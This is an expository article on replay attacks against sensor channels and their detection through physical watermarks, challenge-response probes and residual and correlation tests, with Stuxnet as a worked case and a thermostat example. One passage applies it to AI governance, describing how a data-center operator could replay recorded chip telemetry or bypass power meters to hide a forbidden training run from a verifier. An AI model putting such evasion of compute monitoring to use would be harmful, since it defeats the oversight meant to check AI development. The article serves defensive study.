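# Detecting Replayed Sensor Data with Physical Watermarks and Challenge-Response Probes

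## Replayed sensor data and why ordinary alarms miss it

In a replay attack on a monitoring system, someone with access to the sensor channel first records genuine readings while everything runs normally. The attacker later sends that recording in place of the current readings to hide other activity. The people who rely on the channel receive real data from the system, but the data is old.

Control engineers have developed two kinds of defense. A physical watermark is a small, secret, random signal that the defender adds to a system's control input, so that its effect should appear in the measurements. A challenge-response probe is an unpredictable request or stimulus that only a live system can answer correctly in time. Both work because a recording cannot react to anything that happens after the attacker made it. Most of the theory comes from work on factories, water networks and power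 grids. AI governance researchers now want something similar for data centers, whose owners might one day have reasons to misreport what their chips are doing.

In *Secure control against replay attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli (2009) gave the first mathematical model of a replay attack on a control system. They compared the attack to an intruder playing old footage into security cameras. When they presented the paper, malware that did much the same thing to an industrial plant had already existed for about two years, but nobody had yet recognized it.

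That malware was Stuxnet, and its target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where gas centrifuges ran in linked groups of 164, called cascades. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyzes the oldest recovered version, which ran on the industrial controllers that operated the cascades' valves. It waited roughly a month for the process to settle. Among other conditions, certain valves had to hold still for 300 successive snapshots and most pressures had to lie in the expected range. It then copied the controller's inputs and outputs 21 times, one second apart. Next, it closed 110 of the 164 sets of centrifuge valves in each of six cascades, so that gas kept flowing in but had trouble getting out, and it fed back the stored values while it did so. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) reports that those 21 seconds were sent in a constant loop to the control-room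 screens and to any alarm software. The code aimed to raise the pressure to five times normal, but it is unclear whether it ever did. The better-known versions of 2009 and 2010 instead sped up and slowed down the centrifuge rotors and, contrary to many accounts, did not replay data. They suspended the controller's normal program, which left the last normal speeds in memory, where any screen would read them.

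### How a residual alarm works

A thermostat and an electric heater keep a room warm. Engineers call the room the plant, meaning the process they want to control. The thermometer is the sensor, and the heater is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. The thermostat's computer is the controller. Once a minute, it reads the thermometer and sets the heater's power.

A simple model is enough to predict what the thermometer should read next. Say it is 0 °C outside, so that the room's temperature and its excess over the outdoor air are the same number. Then

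$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + v_k .$$

Here $x_k$ is the true temperature at minute $k$, $A$ is the fraction of the warmth that remains a minute later, $u_k$ is the heater's power, $B$ is the warming per unit of power, and $w_k$ stands for drafts and other random disturbances. The thermometer reading is $y_k$, with random error $v_k$, and $C$ is 1. In a real plant with dozens of valves and gauges, the same letters stand for vectors and matrices.

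Thermometer readings are noisy, so the controller estimates the true temperature, and the standard tool for this is the Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next reading from its current estimate and the heater command. When the reading arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction toward the reading. The noisier the thermometer is compared with random changes in the room's temperature, the smaller this correction is. If the prediction was 20.0 degrees, the reading is 20.3 and the correction factor is 0.4, the new estimate is 20.12.

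The difference between the reading and the prediction, 0.3 degrees in this case, is the residual. While the model is right and nothing is wrong, residuals are pure noise, with an average of zero and a known spread. An alarm can therefore watch their size. The chi-squared detector adds up the squared residuals over the last $N$ readings, each scaled by its normal spread:

$$g_k = \sum_{i=k-N+1}^{k} z_i^{\top}\, \mathcal{P}^{-1} z_i ,$$

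where $z_i$ is the residual at time $i$ and $\mathcal{P}$ is the covariance of the residuals in normal operation (for a single thermometer, just their variance). If the sum exceeds a threshold, the alarm sounds. The name comes from the chi-squared distribution, which the sum follows when all is well. With one thermometer and a window of ten readings the sum averages 10, and a threshold of about 18.3 gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning that one window in twenty trips the alarm with nothing wrong.

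Suppose the usual spread of the residuals is 0.2 degrees. If someone leaves a window open and the readings stay about 0.6 degrees below prediction, the sum climbs to around 100. Detectors of this kind work well against broken parts and other accidental faults, which engineers built them to catch.

### Why the recording passes

Suppose an attacker records the thermometer's readings for an hour on Tuesday evening, while the thermostat holds the room at 20 °C. On Wednesday evening, the attacker opens the window and replays the recorded readings.

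The filter predicts each reading from earlier readings and the heater commands. The earlier readings are replayed from Tuesday. The controller computes new commands, but it bases them on a temperature estimate that comes from those readings, so it issues the same commands as on Tuesday. The filter then makes the same predictions, and the residuals match Tuesday's, which were ordinary noise, even though the room is getting cold.

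A replay can be detectable when playback begins, because the filter's estimate is left over from Wednesday and differs a little from Tuesday's, which throws off the first few residuals. In many systems this gap shrinks at every step. If it halves each minute, a gap of 0.4 degrees is down to 0.025 after four minutes, well under the thermometer's noise. Whether it shrinks depends on a single matrix that combines the plant model with the controller and filter settings. According to *Physical watermarking for replay attack detection in continuous-time systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021), if that matrix is unstable, the gap grows and exposes any long replay, but if it is stable, the gap dies out and the detector is "completely useless" against replay.

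The alarm is useless in the sense that its probability of sounding during the attack converges to the false-alarm rate. An alarm that sounds in 5 percent of windows when there is no attack will also sound in 5 percent of windows during the replay, and lowering the threshold raises both rates together. A more sophisticated test on the same residuals would do no better because, as Liu, Mo and Johansson write in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, the replayed data and the real data share exactly the same statistics. The problem does not seem to be limited to the linear plant model used above and in most of this work. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026) found in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* that a residual alarm on its own can also miss replay when the plant is nonlinear.

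(One cheap check might have caught Stuxnet. Sensor noise seldom repeats itself digit for digit, and a 21-second loop repeats itself almost three times a minute, so a program that compared each stretch of readings with the one before would have found the copies. But a recording as long as the attack needs no loop, and a little random noise on top of the playback spoils an exact match with older archives.)

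The attacker also doesn't need to understand how the room behaves. Someone who invents readings has to reproduce the noise, the slow drift, and the way the temperature follows the heater. With several sensors, the readings also have to move together as real ones do. A recording already has all of these features. Yaghooti and colleagues add that the attacker doesn't need to be able to decrypt the messages, because an encrypted reading can be replayed as well as an unencrypted one if nothing in it shows how old it is.

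The attacker does need a steady state, in which the readings hover around constant levels and are expected to stay there. Mo and Sinopoli include this condition in their description of the attack. If a householder turns the thermostat up to 23 °C halfway through the playback, the predictions rise, the recorded readings stay at 20 °C, and the alarm goes off. This is presumably why Stuxnet waited a month for the valves to settle. Its developers knew the plant in extraordinary detail, but in Langner's account they used most of that knowledge to raise the pressure without triggering a shutdown, so looping the recording seems to have been the easy part.

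### What signatures and timestamps protect

Computer security has a standard remedy for replayed messages, but it does not fully solve the problem of replayed sensor data. The sensor and receiver share a secret key. The sensor uses the key to compute a short tag, called a message authentication code, from each reading, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. A digital signature does the same job, but the receiver checks it with a public key. The tag prevents forgery but not replay, because an old message still has a valid tag. The sensor therefore includes the time in the message before computing the tag, so the receiver can tell when a reading is old. Alternatively, the receiver sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only a reply that includes it.

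These tools work, and plants that can use them should. Many cannot, because industrial controllers stay in service for many years and the older ones lack the computing power. Chen and colleagues describe a lighter variant, in which the sensor scrambles each reading with a random number and the receiver unscrambles it with the same number. A replayed reading comes out garbled. However, the sensor and receiver must stay synchronized, which requires either a secret agreed on beforehand or an extra channel that an attacker may also be able to access.

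The larger problem is that these measures protect only the link between the device that signs the readings and the device that checks them. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues give the example of an attacker who heats a temperature sensor locally. In the room with the heater, an attacker could do this by holding a candle under the thermometer. The reading would be fresh and carry a valid tag, but it would not be the temperature of the room. An attacker can also record the voltage on the wire between the probe and the circuit that digitizes it, then replay the recording on that wire later. The circuit would sign the replayed voltage as it would a real one.

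The attacker may also already be inside the device that holds the signing key. Stuxnet's code sat in the controller, between the electrical inputs and the legitimate program. If the controller had signed its reports to the control room, it would have put valid, current signatures on looped data. Separate signatures from each sensor, checked somewhere beyond the controller, would have exposed the loop. Langner also reconstructs, with some admitted uncertainty, a second deception in which the malicious code overwrote the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the equipment downstream treated any pressure, however high, as normal. Sensor signatures would probably not have exposed this, because the readings were false at their source rather than replayed.

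Reading back a controller's program from an infected computer did not expose Stuxnet either. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) found in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that Stuxnet intercepted the engineer's request and returned a copy of the program with its own code removed.

### Watching and probing

The residual alarm is a passive check, in which the defender analyzes the data that arrives. In active detection, the defender changes something in the system and looks for the consequence, as the householder did by accident when turning up the thermostat.

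Weerakkody and colleagues, who draw this distinction, call the physical watermark a "cyber-physical nonce". An ordinary nonce is a random number sent in a message, and the reply proves that the message is fresh. Here, the controller adds a small random amount, positive or negative, to the heater's power each minute, and the reply is the slight wobble this causes in the room's real temperature. Tuesday's recording contains the response to Tuesday's random amounts, which are unrelated to Wednesday's. The same test applies to the candle and the doctored wire, since the false temperature would have to wobble in the right way at the right times to pass. This assumes that the attacker cannot read the heater commands. An attacker who can, and who has a good model of the room, can work out the correct wobble and fake it.

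The watermark is a secret signal that runs all or nearly all the time. It is small enough for the process to tolerate, so the defender needs many readings to tell whether it is present despite the noise. It also reduces performance for as long as it runs, because the heater is no longer at its best setting. The other kind of test is an occasional challenge, in which the defender cuts the heater for ten minutes at an unpredictable moment and checks that the temperature falls. The response is large and easy to judge, but it shows only that the readings were live during those ten minutes, and an attacker who notices the challenge in time can switch the live readings back on.

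A challenge to a computer can be a computing task. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), a challenger sends large matrix multiplications to graphics processors, the chips that do much of the world's AI computing, and checks the answers with far less computation than it takes to produce them.

The most likely user of such checks is the verifier of an international agreement on AI. The verifier's position resembles that of the control-room staff at Natanz, except that the possible deceiver is the operator who runs the machines. Suppose the agreement forbids training runs above a certain size. The verifier receives on-chip telemetry, which consists of the power, utilization and memory figures that the accelerators and their host software report about themselves. An operator who has recorded a week of permitted work can play it back during a forbidden run. An alarm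 that compares the figures with a model of permitted work would not sound, because the replayed figures fit the model, as they did with the thermostat. Signatures from the chips help only to the extent that the chips can be trusted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that the verifier would need uncompromised hardware and software to run its checks.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests drawing on several independent sources, such as performance counters and power readings, because an attacker would then have to falsify every one of them. This is sound advice if the sources are independent. But an operator who controls all the channels can record them over the same period and replay them together, and the recordings will agree because the original readings did. An extra source adds most when it is outside the operator's control,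 such as an external meter on the electricity supply. A few standard meters may be enough for a whole data center, but an operator could evade them without altering their data by drawing power through a hidden cable or from an unmetered backup generator.

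## Adding a secret random signal and checking the measurements for it

Mo and Sinopoli proposed the physical watermark, which they called an authentication signal, in the same 2009 paper that modeled the replay attack. The present name comes from *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*, by Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015). According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the 2015 paper also allowed random signals whose successive values depend on each other, and it gave the strongest possible test for the signal in a single reading.

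The defender needs a model of the plant, a controller built on that model, and a source of random numbers that the attacker cannot see. The heated room has all three, and with round numbers we can calculate by hand how much the watermark improves detection and how much it degrades control performance.

### The filter and the controller

Measure everything in the room from its normal state. Now $x_k$ is the number of degrees above or below 20 °C, and $u_k$ is the heater's power above or below its usual setting, in units that warm the room by one degree within a minute. The model keeps its form, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$ and $y_k = Cx_k + v_k$. Let $A = 0.9$ and $B = C = 1$, and let the drafts $w_k$ and the thermometer errors $v_k$ each have variance 1. (Nobody would want to live in a room this drafty, but the arithmetic is easy.)

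The Kalman filter repeats three steps every minute:

$$z_k = y_k - C\hat{x}_{k|k-1}, \qquad \hat{x}_{k|k} = \hat{x}_{k|k-1} + K z_k, \qquad \hat{x}_{k+1|k} = A\hat{x}_{k|k} + B u_k .$$

The symbol $\hat{x}_{k|k-1}$ stands for the estimate of minute $k$'s temperature from readings up to minute $k-1$. The first step computes the residual, the second corrects the estimate, and the third predicts the next minute. The correction factor $K$, called the Kalman gain, depends on the variance $P$ of the prediction error:

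$$K = PC^{\top}(CPC^{\top}+R)^{-1}, \qquad P = APA^{\top} + Q - APC^{\top}(CPC^{\top}+R)^{-1}CPA^{\top},$$

where $Q$ and $R$ are the covariances of $w_k$ and $v_k$. In the room the second equation reduces to $P^2 - 0.81P - 1 = 0$, so $P$ is 1.484 and $K$ is 0.597. The residual has variance $\mathcal{P} = CPC^{\top} + R = 2.484$.

The controller in this theory is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which minimizes the long-run average of

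$$x_k^{\top} W x_k + u_k^{\top} V u_k .$$

The weights $W$ and $V$ set how much the householder minds a wrong temperature and how much a change in heating. Both are 1 here. The best controller multiplies the current estimate by a fixed gain:

$$u_k^* = L\hat{x}_{k|k}, \qquad L = -(B^{\top}SB+V)^{-1}B^{\top}SA .$$

The matrix $S$ prices a bad starting point: if the room starts $x$ degrees off, the best control still incurs an extra future cost of $x^{\top}Sx$. It solves an equation that mirrors the one for $P$,

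$$S = A^{\top}SA + W - A^{\top}SB(B^{\top}SB+V)^{-1}B^{\top}SA ,$$

and since every variance and weight in the room is 1, $S$ is also 1.484. The gain $L$ is then $-0.538$, so when the estimate is one degree too warm, the controller turns the heater down by 0.538 units. The average cost is 1.91, of which 1.62 comes from temperature errors and the rest from heater adjustments.

### The residual during a replay

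The attacker in Mo and Sinopoli's model can read every sensor, replace every reading, and push the plant with an input of their own. During the attack,

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + B^a u^a_k + w_k, \qquad y'_k = y_{k-\tau},$$

where $u^a_k$ is the harmful input, $B^a$ describes how it enters the plant, $y'_k$ is the reading that the controller receives, and $\tau$ is the age of the recording.

The controller no longer receives any information about the true temperature, so the alarm can't respond to the damage, however large it is. Suppose the attacker opens the window, which cools the room by one degree a minute. With replayed readings, the room settles 10 degrees below normal, where the tenth of the gap it recovers each minute equals the one degree it loses. With real readings, the controller would have held the drop to about 2 degrees, and the sum of ten normalized squared residuals would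 have averaged about 20, above the alarm threshold of 18.3.

To find the residual during the replay, put the controller's command into the filter's prediction step:

$$\hat{x}_{k+1|k} = (A+BL)(I-KC)\,\hat{x}_{k|k-1} + (A+BL)K\,y'_k .$$

On Tuesday, when the attacker made the recording, the filter ran the same update on the same readings. Only its starting estimate was different. Write $\hat{x}'$ and $z'$ for Tuesday's estimates and residuals, $d_k = \hat{x}_{k|k-1} - \hat{x}'_{k|k-1}$ for the gap between the two predictions, and $\mathcal{A} = (A+BL)(I-KC)$. Subtract one update from the other and the readings cancel:

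$$d_{k+1} = \mathcal{A}\,d_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z_k = z'_k - C\mathcal{A}^k d_0 .$$

Yaghooti and colleagues show why the chi-squared detector fails. If $\mathcal{A}$ is stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, its powers shrink to zero and the residuals converge to Tuesday's. Those came from normal operation, so the probability that their sum of squares exceeds the threshold is by definition the false-alarm rate. In the room, $\mathcal{A} = (0.9 - 0.538)(1 - 0.597) = 0.146$, so a starting gap of one degree shrinks to 0.146 degrees after one minute and 0.02 degrees after two.

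If $\mathcal{A}$ is unstable, the gap grows and the detection rate goes to one. This can happen even in a well-designed system. The controller design guarantees that $A+BL$ is stable, and the filter design guarantees the same for $A(I-KC)$, but $\mathcal{A}$ multiplies one factor from each, and neither guarantee covers that product. In a plant with one state and one sensor, both factors of $\mathcal{A}$ are always smaller than 1 in magnitude, so a residual alarm can never catch a long replay there. An unstable $\mathcal{A}$ requires at least two states, and even then it occurs only by chance unless the designer aims for it. Weerakkody and colleagues add that the alarm also misses a replay when the command depends only on the latest reading, as in a simple thermostat.

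### Adding the watermark

Each minute the controller draws a random number $\Delta u_k$ and adds it to the best command:

$$u_k = L\hat{x}_{k|k} + \Delta u_k, \qquad \Delta u_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

In the basic scheme, the draws are Gaussian and independent of each other and of everything else in the system. Their mean is zero so that they do not warm or cool the room on average. For the room, $\Sigma$ is a single variance, $s$.

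The controller also gives the filter the full command, including the random part. During normal operation, the filter's prediction therefore includes the effect of the random part, and the residuals have the same distribution as they would without a watermark. The watermark causes no extra false alarms as long as the model is accurate.

During a replay the readings contain the effects of Tuesday's nudges, $\Delta u'_k$, while the filter works with Wednesday's. The gap between the two predictions now follows

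$$d_{k+1} = \mathcal{A}\,d_k + B(\Delta u_k - \Delta u'_k).$$

Suppose the gap is zero, Wednesday's nudge is $+0.6$ and Tuesday's was $-0.4$. Wednesday's prediction includes a 0.6-degree rise that the recording does not contain and omits the recording's 0.4-degree drop. The prediction is therefore one degree higher than Tuesday's, and the residual is one degree lower. By the next minute, only 0.146 of that degree remains in the gap, but each day has contributed a new nudge.

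The gap therefore never dies out. Wednesday's nudges alone would give it a long-run covariance of

$$\mathcal{U} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \mathcal{A}^i B \Sigma B^{\top} (\mathcal{A}^i)^{\top},$$

and Tuesday's independent nudges contribute the same amount again, for a total of $2\mathcal{U}$. Tuesday's residual $z'_k$ is independent of the gap, because Tuesday's filter knew Tuesday's nudges and had already allowed for them. The two variances add, and for a plant with $m$ sensors the expected normalized square of the residual under replay is

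$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_k^{\top}\mathcal{P}^{-1}z_k\right] \;\to\; m + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(C^{\top}\mathcal{P}^{-1}C\,\mathcal{U}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In normal operation the value is $m$. In the room, $\mathcal{U} = s/(1-0.146^2) = 1.022s$, so the expected value rises from 1 to

$$1 + \frac{2 \times 1.022\,s}{2.484} = 1 + 0.82\,s .$$

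The chi-squared detector adds up $N$ of these, so the average of the sum rises from $N$ to $N(1+0.82s)$. The detector's alarm rate no longer falls back to the false-alarm rate, however long the replay lasts.

### What the watermark costs

The heater is now slightly off its best setting every minute. A nudge of size $\Delta u$ costs $V\Delta u^2$ at once, because the householder pays for heater adjustments. It also moves the temperature by $B\Delta u$, and by the meaning of $S$ that displacement costs a further $B^{\top}SB\,\Delta u^2$ over the following minutes, even if the controller handles it perfectly. The terms that multiply the nudge by the rest of the command average to zero, because the nudge has zero mean and is independent of everything that came before. The average cost therefore becomes

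$$J' = J + \mathrm{tr}\!\left[(V + B^{\top}SB)\,\Sigma\right].$$

In the room this is $1.91 + 2.48s$. The factor 2.48 equals the residual variance only because every weight and variance in the example is 1. Averaged over time, about 40 percent of the extra cost comes from the nudge itself and 60 percent from the discomfort that follows.

A watermark with $s = 0.2$, or a typical nudge of about 0.45 units, raises the cost by 26 percent but raises the average squared residual during a replay by only 16 percent. With $s = 1$, the cost more than doubles and the squared residual rises by 82 percent. Both the added cost and the rise in the detector's average are linear in $\Sigma$, so finding the best watermark is a tractable optimization problem. Linearity also means that scaling the watermark up or down does not improve the ratio of the detector's rise to the added cost.

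A defender could avoid making control worse by adding the secret signal to the readings instead of the heater, as in the scrambling variant that Chen and colleagues describe. The signal never reaches the plant, so control is as good as before, as Liu and colleagues note of a version that uses a pair of matching filters. But *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) points out that these methods may fail when the attacker can reach the reading before the signal is added, as with the doctored wire between the probe and its circuit. Nudging the heater avoids this problem because the nudge has already affected the room's temperature when the thermometer measures it. A recording substituted at any later point, including on the wire, reflects the wrong nudges.

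### Comparing the residuals with the known signal

The chi-squared detector uses only the size of the residuals. This wastes information, because the defender knows every nudge and can therefore predict which way each residual should tend to go if the readings are old. This is easiest to see in a plant without feedback, which Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018) analyze in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*. Each reading from such a plant is noise plus the fading effects of past nudges, which the defender can calculate. Live readings scatter around the calculated value, while replayed readings scatter more widely around zero because they carry the effects of nudges from an unknown earlier time.

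With feedback, the same comparison applies to the residuals. In normal operation a residual has mean zero and covariance $\mathcal{P}$. During a replay its covariance is $\mathcal{P} + C\,\mathcal{U}C^{\top}$, and its mean, given the nudges the defender has sent, is

$$\mu_k = -C\sum_{i<k}\mathcal{A}^{k-1-i}B\,\Delta u_i .$$

In the room this is minus the last nudge, minus 0.146 times the one before, and so on. The test in the 2015 paper measures how badly the residual fits the first description and subtracts how badly it fits the second:

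$$g = z_k^{\top}\mathcal{P}^{-1}z_k - (z_k-\mu_k)^{\top}(\mathcal{P}+C\,\mathcal{U}C^{\top})^{-1}(z_k-\mu_k).$$

A large $g$ indicates replay. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of a single residual detects more replays at the same false-alarm rate.

Take $s = 1$, and suppose the last nudge was $+1$ and the earlier ones were zero. A replayed residual would then center on $-1$. A residual of $-2$ gives $g = 4/2.484 - 1/3.506 = 1.3$, which suggests replay, while a residual of $+2$ gives $g = 4/2.484 - 9/3.506 = -1.0$, which suggests live data. The chi-squared detector gives both residuals the same score, 1.6.

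One can also build a test from correlation alone. Naha and colleagues show that the covariance between the residual and the latest nudge is zero in normal operation and $-CB\Sigma$ during a replay, which in the room is simply $-s$. So multiply each residual by the nudge that preceded it, add up the products over the window, and divide by the normal spread of that sum:

$$T = \frac{\sum_k z_k\,\Delta u_{k-1}}{\sqrt{\mathcal{P}\sum_k \Delta u_{k-1}^2}} .$$

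With live readings, $T$ follows the standard normal distribution, so sounding an alarm when $T$ falls below $-1.645$ gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Here are approximate detection rates in the room for this test and for the chi-squared detector, each with ten readings and the same false-alarm rate.

| Watermark variance $s$ | Average cost | Mean normalized squared residual under replay | Detection rate, size only | Detection rate, correlation |
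|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 5% | – |
| 0.2 | 2.41 | 1.16 | 11% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3.15 | 1.41 | 23% | 41% |
| 1 | 4.40 | 1.82 | 44% | 60% |

None of these rates is high for ten readings, but replays usually last longer, and the correlation test improves far more than the size test as readings accumulate. With 100 readings and $s = 0.2$, the size test catches about 30 percent of replays and the correlation test about 87 percent.

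A weak watermark barely changes the size of the residuals. At $s = 0.2$, the size test must distinguish a variance of 2.89 from one of 2.48, and the variance of a short run of ordinary noise can easily differ by that much. The correlation test checks whether the residuals tend to have the opposite sign to the nudges. Ordinary noise is unrelated to the nudges, so it tends to cancel out of the sum.

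The difference has a simple mathematical form. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence an average reading gives, during an attack, that the attack is under way. For a test that sees only the residual and for one that also sees the latest nudge, it is

$$D_{\text{size}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.82s - \ln(1+0.82s)\right], \qquad D_{\text{known}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.82s - \ln(1+0.42s)\right].$$

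The second expression is the formula of Naha and colleagues with the room's numbers in it. For small $s$, the first expression is about $0.17s^2$ and the second about $0.20s$, so halving the watermark's variance removes about three quarters of the size test's evidence but only half of the evidence from the test that uses the known signal. At $s = 1$, using the known signal roughly doubles the evidence in each reading. At $s = 0.1$, where the watermark costs 13 percent, it multiplies the evidence by about 13. Using the known signal therefore helps most with weak watermarks, which a plant manager is likely to accept.

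This calculation assumes that a nudge reaches the thermometer within one step. If the heater warms a pipe that then warms the room, the latest nudge has no effect on the next reading, so $CB$ and the covariance are both zero. When the effect takes several steps to arrive, Naha and colleagues pair each residual with the nudge from that many steps earlier.

### Telling a replay from a fault

Knowing the signal also helps the defender tell whether an alarm comes from a replay or a faulty sensor. Suppose the thermometer wears out and the variance of its errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. The residuals become as large, on average, as they would during a replay with $s = 1$, and the chi-squared detector raises an alarm in both cases. But the worn thermometer still responds to the heater, and its extra errors are unrelated to the nudges, so the correlation between the nudges and the residuals stays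 at zero.

The doctoral thesis *Secure Detection in Cyberphysical Control Systems* (2014) proposed a correlation test that compares the readings themselves with the readings a model predicts. Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli describe a version of it in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems*. The defender runs a second, simulated plant that has no noise and no input except the watermark:

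$$\tilde{x}_{k+1} = (A+BL)\tilde{x}_k + B\,\Delta u_k, \qquad \tilde{y}_k = C\tilde{x}_k .$$

The simulated reading $\tilde{y}_k$ is the part of the real reading that the watermark should have caused. The defender multiplies it by the real reading. In the room, the product averages $1.15s$ when the readings are live and zero when they are replayed, so the alarm sounds when the sum of the products is too small. When recent nudges happen to cancel, $\tilde{y}_k$ is close to zero and the product is small whether or not there is an attack. The detector skips those moments, which prevents false alarms but delays detection. An attacker who cannot see the nudges does not know which moments the detector skips.

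Weerakkody and colleagues prove that the average product is zero for any false readings that are independent of the watermark, whether the attacker recorded them or computed them from a model. Attackers who can learn something about the watermark are harder to detect. They recommend running the residual alarm and the correlation test together, the first to detect a problem and the second to determine whether a fault or an attack caused it.

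The correlation test can distinguish many faults from a replay, but not all. It checks whether commands are reaching the sensor through the plant, and a broken actuator also interrupts that path. If the heater's fuse blows, the watermark's nudges stop reaching the room, and the readings lose their correlation with the watermark just as they do in a replay. If the heater runs at half power, they lose half of it. An operator who gets this alarm should probably check the heater before assuming an attack.

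### Detection rates in simulations

The scheme's designers tested it mostly in simulation. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody and colleagues used a standard laboratory problem in which two pumps control the water levels in two of four connected tanks and two sensors measure the levels. They averaged results across 1,000 trials, using a chi-squared detector that sums over ten readings and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With two sensors, this sum averages 20 in normal operation, and the alarm threshold is about 31.4.

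The replay began ten seconds into each run. Without a watermark, the average of the sum stayed below the threshold. With a watermark that raised the control cost by 30 percent, the average rose above the threshold, so a replay must have set off the alarm in roughly half of all windows or more. The detection rate rose as the extra cost increased from 10 to 100 percent.

Detection is much worse in the heated room on the same terms. There, a watermark that adds 30 percent to the control cost raises the average sum over ten readings only from 10 to 11.9, against a threshold of 18.3, and the size test catches about 12 percent of replays. In the tank simulation, the defender could vary two pumps, and the watermark was the later kind, whose successive values are related. A detection rate from one plant is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another, and a defender has to compute the tradeoff between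 control cost and detection from the plant's own matrices.

Naha and colleagues measured how long detection takes instead of how often a fixed window triggers the alarm. Their detector uses a cumulative sum test, which keeps a running total. For each new reading, the detector adds the logarithm of how many times more likely that reading and the latest value of the secret signal are under replay than under normal operation. It resets the total to zero whenever the total would go negative. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold, which the defender sets from the shortest acceptable average time between false alarms.

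In a simulated plant with two inputs and one sensor, the cumulative sum test detected replays sooner than the 2015 test at the same extra control cost, with both tests held to the same minimum average time between false alarms. Most of its advantage probably comes from carrying weak evidence forward from one reading to the next, whereas the 2015 test, in the form compared, judges each residual by itself. The comparison does not show how much using the known signal helps, because both tests use it, the 2015 test with the whole history of nudges and the cumulative sum test with only the latest.

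## Choosing how strong the signal is and when to send it

A defender who adds a watermark has to decide how much control performance to give up for it. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, treat this as an optimization problem: make a replay as visible as possible while keeping the extra control cost within a budget $\delta$. In the notation of the heated room, the defender chooses the watermark covariance $\Sigma$ to solve

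$$\max_{\Sigma \succeq 0}\; \mathrm{tr}\!\left(C^{\top}\mathcal{P}^{-1}C\,\mathcal{U}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{tr}\!\left[(V+B^{\top}SB)\,\Sigma\right] \le \delta .$$

The first trace is half the rise in the average normalized squared residual during a replay. Liu and colleagues maximize this trace instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence would be a more natural goal, since it measures the evidence in each reading, but it is convex in $\Sigma$ and therefore hard to maximize. They justify the substitution by showing that the divergence lies between two bounds that both grow with the trace.

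Because the room has only one heater, the best watermark uses the whole allowed increase in control cost, $\delta$, which gives $s = \delta/2.48$. If the householder accepts a 26 percent increase, $s = 0.2$.

### How many readings the test needs

With $s = 0.2$ and ten readings, each test caught fewer than a quarter of replays. A defender might want a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 99 percent.

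Over many readings, the sum of $N$ normalized squared residuals is close to normally distributed. With live readings its mean is $N$ and its standard deviation $\sqrt{2N}$. During a replay both are 1.165 times as large. The threshold has to lie 2.33 standard deviations above the live mean and 2.33 below the replay mean:

$$N + 2.33\sqrt{2N} = 1.165N - 2.33 \times 1.165\sqrt{2N} .$$

This gives $\sqrt{N} \approx 43.3$, or about 1,900 readings. At one reading a minute, the size test takes 31 hours.

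The correlation statistic $T$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 with live readings. During a replay, its mean is $-\sqrt{Ns/\mathcal{P}} = -0.284\sqrt{N}$ and its standard deviation is about 1.06. The same requirement becomes $0.284\sqrt{N} = 2.33 \times 2.06$, so $N$ is about 285, which is just under five hours of readings.

| Watermark variance $s$ | Extra control cost | Readings needed, size only | Readings needed, correlation |
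|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 27,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 6,900 | 550 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 1,900 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 370 | 125 |
| 1 | 130% | 120 | 70 |

Even at $s = 0.05$, the correlation test needs only about 18 hours, so a patient defender can make the watermark quite cheap.

Collecting more readings only helps if the model is accurate, though. A model that overstates the heater's effect by 10 percent predicts too large a response to every nudge, so even live readings show a tenth of the correlation that a replay would. This raises the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 3 percent over 285 readings, and to about 20 percent over 2,850.

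### Which actuators to nudge, and in what rhythm

A plant with several actuators gives the defender more to choose. Write $H = V + B^{\top}SB$ for the cost of a nudge and

$$M = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} B^{\top}(\mathcal{A}^i)^{\top}C^{\top}\mathcal{P}^{-1}C\mathcal{A}^iB$$

for its visibility. The problem is then to maximize $\mathrm{tr}(M\Sigma)$ while $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma) \le \delta$. A nudge in direction $q$ has visibility $q^{\top}Mq$ and costs $q^{\top}Hq$. No mixture of directions can have a better ratio than the best single direction, so the solution is

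$$\Sigma^* = qq^{\top}, \qquad H^{-1}Mq = \lambda_{\max}\,q, \qquad q^{\top}Hq = \delta .$$

Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a plant without feedback. In practice, the controller draws one random number at each step and multiplies it by a fixed pattern, such as two parts pump to one part heater. Naha and colleagues maximize the divergence itself. Their best signal also follows a single pattern, but they have to search for it numerically and may find only a local optimum. In their simulated plant with two inputs, the optimized pattern detected replays sooner than equal, independent noise on both inputs, with the same loss of control performance. Some sensors may barely respond to the chosen pattern, so an attacker who replays only those sensors' data would be harder to catch.

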